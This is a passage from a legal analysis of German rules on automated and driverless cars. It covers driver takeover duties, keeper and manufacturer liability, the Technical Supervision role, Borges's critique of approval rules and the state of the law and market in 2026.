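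3. let the driver override it or switch it off at any time;
4. recognise when the driver has to take control;
5. alert the driver to this with enough time in reserve, by a signal they can see, hear, feel or otherwise perceive;
6. warn the driver if they use it contrary to the system description.

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these requirements.

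Whoever activates the automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still legally the driver, even when not steering. § 1b allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay if the system prompts them, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the function's intended use no longer exist. For example, if the system description excludes heavy snow, a driver who is reading must take over in a snowstorm even if no warning has sounded.

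The manufacturer has some influence over the driver's duties because it describes the system's intended use. In *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge im Straßenverkehr* ("Automated vehicles in road traffic"), an article from about 2020, Borges reports the criticism that this turns manufacturers into substitute legislators. A narrow description could also help a manufacturer in a liability dispute, since there would be more situations in which the driver should have switched the system off.

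### How quickly must the driver react?

Suppose the son in Cologne has borrowed a level 3 car. On the motorway, the car follows another at 95 km/h while he answers his email. The system cannot handle the roadworks ahead and prompts him to take over. He takes over too late, hits the car in front and injures its driver.

The mother is liable as keeper in any case, but whether her son can rebut the presumption of fault in § 18 depends on how quickly he had to take over. During the legislative process, the Bundesrat asked for a reaction time of 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. At 95 km/h, the car travels 40 to 53 metres in that reaction time. The commentators Borges cites say the driver must take over as quickly as the particular situation permits, with no time to check or reflect.

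If the law set a fixed reaction time, the son could prove his defence by showing that he reacted within it. Because it doesn't, a court has to decide afterwards whether he could have acted sooner. If he reacted as fast as anyone could and still hit the car, the system probably gave its warning too late to meet the fifth requirement, which would be evidence of a defect. How quickly a driver must react therefore helps decide whether an accident counts as the driver's mistake or the manufacturer's.

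The data record in § 63a is meant to help with this question. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the car must store its position, when and for how long the system was in use, and any prompts to take over. The record can show how many seconds passed between the prompt and the son's response, but not whether the prompt should have come earlier.

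If the system fails without prompting the son to take over, and nothing obvious should have alerted him, he can prove that he was not at fault. The mother's insurer then bears the loss unless somebody proves a defect. But the law still treats the son as the driver even though the system was driving, so he probably has no claim under § 7 for his own injuries.

### Higher ceilings

Section 12 doubles the ceilings on strict liability for harm caused by automated driving functions, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The research service describes this as compensation for the increased risk.

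The change matters most to the most seriously injured victims. If the cyclist were paralysed and her losses came to €7 million, the ordinary ceiling would leave her €2 million short unless she could prove fault or a defect. Under the higher ceiling, the keeper's strict liability would cover the whole amount. The legislature closed part of the gap in victims' protection by making the keeper liable for more, whereas Borges had proposed adding a second strictly liable party.

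### What Borges thought of the 2017 law

Borges's article is about approval, the procedure for deciding whether a car may use the road. It does not discuss who pays after an accident.

Borges starts from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who controls it. Since 2016, an automated system has met this requirement if it complies with international technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Belgium and Sweden had wanted the treaty to recognise a machine as the driver, but did not succeed. The German amendment of 2017 kept to the treaty's approach. Borges thinks a human on standby is no lasting solution for highly and fully automated driving, so systems at levels 4 and 5 can meet the requirement only by complying with the technical rules.

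An inspector can measure a headlamp, but whether a self-driving car will obey the traffic rules depends on the traffic it meets. Borges therefore concludes that approval must include a reliable forecast of how the car will drive in very different situations, which requires a much broader system of tests.

Borges finds that the German legislature evidently doubted whether approval could do this. § 1a makes the six requirements conditions for operating the car, although they concern how manufacturers design it and one would therefore expect them in the rules on approval.

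Borges also criticizes the manufacturer's declaration, calling the concept not yet mature. The Act provides no express consequence for a missing or false declaration, though Borges infers that nobody may operate an automated car without one. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers cars approved abroad, since the Convention contains no such requirement and Germany might breach it by imposing one.

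His last criticisms concern what happens after the sale. Approval covers the model or car as it was when approved, but the manufacturer will keep changing the software. Under the rules he describes, each change requires a new or amended approval. For map data, he would have the authorities check that the car can update its maps adequately, and would allow its use only while the maps are current. Someone must also ensure that safety updates reach each car. He expects a system for monitoring the safety of cars in use will probably be necessary.

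These points fit Borges's case for manufacturer liability, though he does not make the connection himself in the article. If the law cannot rely on a standby driver in the long run when it permits automated cars, it can hardly rely on that driver's fault as a basis for compensation. A manufacturer that controls the software throughout the car's life also has the kind of control on which Borges based strict liability in 2016. But one could accept everything he says about approval and still leave liability with the keeper.

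### Driverless cars under the 2021 law

The law of 2021 added §§ 1d to 1l. The government wrote in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) that further steps were needed to bring automated and autonomous driving into regular operation. The Bundestag committee wrote in its report on the bill that driverless cars could already be tested on public roads, and that regular operation should begin in defined areas.

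A car with an autonomous driving function must be able to drive within its approved operating area without a driver. The car needs an operating permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, and ordinary registration. A separate authority must approve the operating area.

The 2021 law sets stricter technical requirements than the 2017 law. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, or reaches the limits of what its system can handle, it must bring itself into a "minimal-risk condition" by stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. When some harm is unavoidable, its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone, the system must not use personal characteristics to decide between people.

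The law also creates the Technical Supervision, a natural person who can switch the driving function off and approve manoeuvres from outside. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane in Cologne, and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line:

1. The car stops and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and approves it if it does not endanger traffic.
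4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If the supervisor specifies their own manoeuvre, the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor does not have to watch the journey continuously, so one person could presumably supervise several cars.

The text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz divides the remaining duties between the keeper and the manufacturer. The keeper must have the driving systems maintained regularly and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. According to the research service, the keeper's duties also include daily checks before departure. The manufacturer must assess the risks, prove that the radio link is secure enough, offer training and declare that the car meets the technical requirements. It must also show that the car's electronics are protected against attack for as long as the car is in operation, and report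 and respond to any tampering it discovers.

### Who is liable under the 2021 law?

None of these provisions makes the manufacturer strictly liable. The keeper remains liable, and the rules on data assume this. § 1g requires the keeper to store data when events such as accidents and near-accidents occur, and allows other people to demand the information they need to pursue or contest a claim under § 7.

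The cyclist from the junction could therefore ask the mother for the car's speed, its software version and any commands it had received from outside, which would help establish what the car did. But the list of data does not expressly include what the cameras recorded or how the software interpreted it, so the cyclist may still be unable to show why the car failed to brake.

She would also have difficulty claiming against the supervisor. As the research service explains, the presumption of fault in § 18 does not apply to the Technical Supervision. The supervisor is liable under § 823 of the Civil Code, and the victim has to prove that the supervisor carelessly neglected their duties. The car drove on at the junction without alerting the supervisor, who therefore probably did nothing wrong. The cyclist might succeed if the supervisor had approved a manoeuvre around the delivery van without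 looking at the data.

The law's amendment of the Compulsory Insurance Act (PflVG) at least ensures that a liable supervisor can pay. The keeper of a driverless car must take out liability insurance that also covers the Technical Supervision, but this insurance need not cover the manufacturer.

The research service approves of the decision to retain the keeper's liability because this liability protects accident victims without gaps. The service gave this reason five years after the law, and its papers do not represent the Bundestag's views. Borges's proposal would also keep the keeper liable, so this reason does not count against it.

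Breaches of the new duties could still lead to claims. The service considers that a keeper who neglects maintenance may be liable under § 823(2) of the Civil Code, which covers breaches of statutes that protect others. A victim could try the same argument against a manufacturer that neglected its duties under § 1f, such as protection against hacking. Even if a court accepted the argument, the victim would need to prove a breach, and the manufacturer would be liable only if it was at fault. A manufacturer that fulfilled every duty would not be liable on this basis for an unexplained misreading.

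### Closer to Borges on approval than on liability

The 2021 law deals with several problems that Borges described in his article on approval. The KBA issues an operating permit only if the manufacturer has made its declaration, so a missing declaration now has a clear consequence. The KBA may also collect the stored data, including the software version, to monitor safe operation. Borges thought similar monitoring would be necessary, though nothing in the law shows that the legislature took the idea from him.

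The research service quotes a 2025 position paper in which VDV, the association of German transport companies, reports that pilot projects still have difficulties with updates. VDV does not want an update that only improves comfort to trigger a new assessment of the whole system.

Borges's 2022 chapter on autonomous systems cites the draft of the 2021 law for the requirement that vehicles obey traffic rules. Neither that citation nor his earlier proposal shows what he thought of the draft's liability rules.

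The law changes the kind of keeper his argument must cover. The mother in Cologne would have to find a qualified supervisor and keep her car inside an approved area, which is hardly practical for one family car. In a 2022 study summarised by the research service, the project group innocam.NRW expects level 4 to be used mainly for passenger and goods transport in defined areas, so the typical keeper would be a transport company.

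A company has more control than the mother because it organises maintenance and supervision and decides where the cars run. That makes it more reasonable to leave the risk with the keeper. A company also cannot be physically injured, so cases of an injured keeper with no claim under § 7 become rarer. But unless the company develops its own driving system, it has no more influence than the mother on how the software handles a junction. Disputes over who has the central role, the test in Borges's chapter, would therefore become more likely.

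### The position in 2026

The legislature returned to the subject in 2026 but did not add manufacturer liability. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated", including in the rule on liability ceilings. It also accepts an EU type approval in place of the KBA's national operating permit for driverless cars. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March with amendments on other points, and the Bundesrat consented on 8 May. An August bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), cites the Road Traffic Act as last amended on 12 May, apparently by this law.

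Carmakers have used the rules for few cars. According to an evaluation of the 2017 law published by the Bundestag, nobody had yet registered a car with such functions in Germany. The research service reports that the KBA had approved two level 3 systems by April 2026. Mercedes-Benz offered one for up to 95 km/h and BMW one for up to 60 km/h, each for a surcharge of about €6,000. There are no public figures on how many customers bought them. Early in 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping level 3 from their new models, reportedly because of high costs and low demand.

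The KBA reported in April that no level 4 vehicle in Germany had an operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing level 3 or 4 functions, and around 15 projects were trying out buses and shuttles in German cities. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were aiming to start robotaxi services for business customers during 2026. The alternative, EU type approval, was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. According to most of the studies and companies that the service consulted, the main obstacle to wider use was the lack of internationally uniform rules.

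The research service nevertheless considers the relationship between insurers and manufacturers the biggest unresolved liability problem. It says that recourse is often slow and often fails because the insurer cannot prove a specific breach of duty or has too little access to the system's data. This supports Borges's doubts about relying on a defect, but only weakly, because the service relies on a short article in a legal journal and gives no figures. German insurers can also have had little experience of such claims, because there are so few level 3 cars and no level 4 cars in regular operation.
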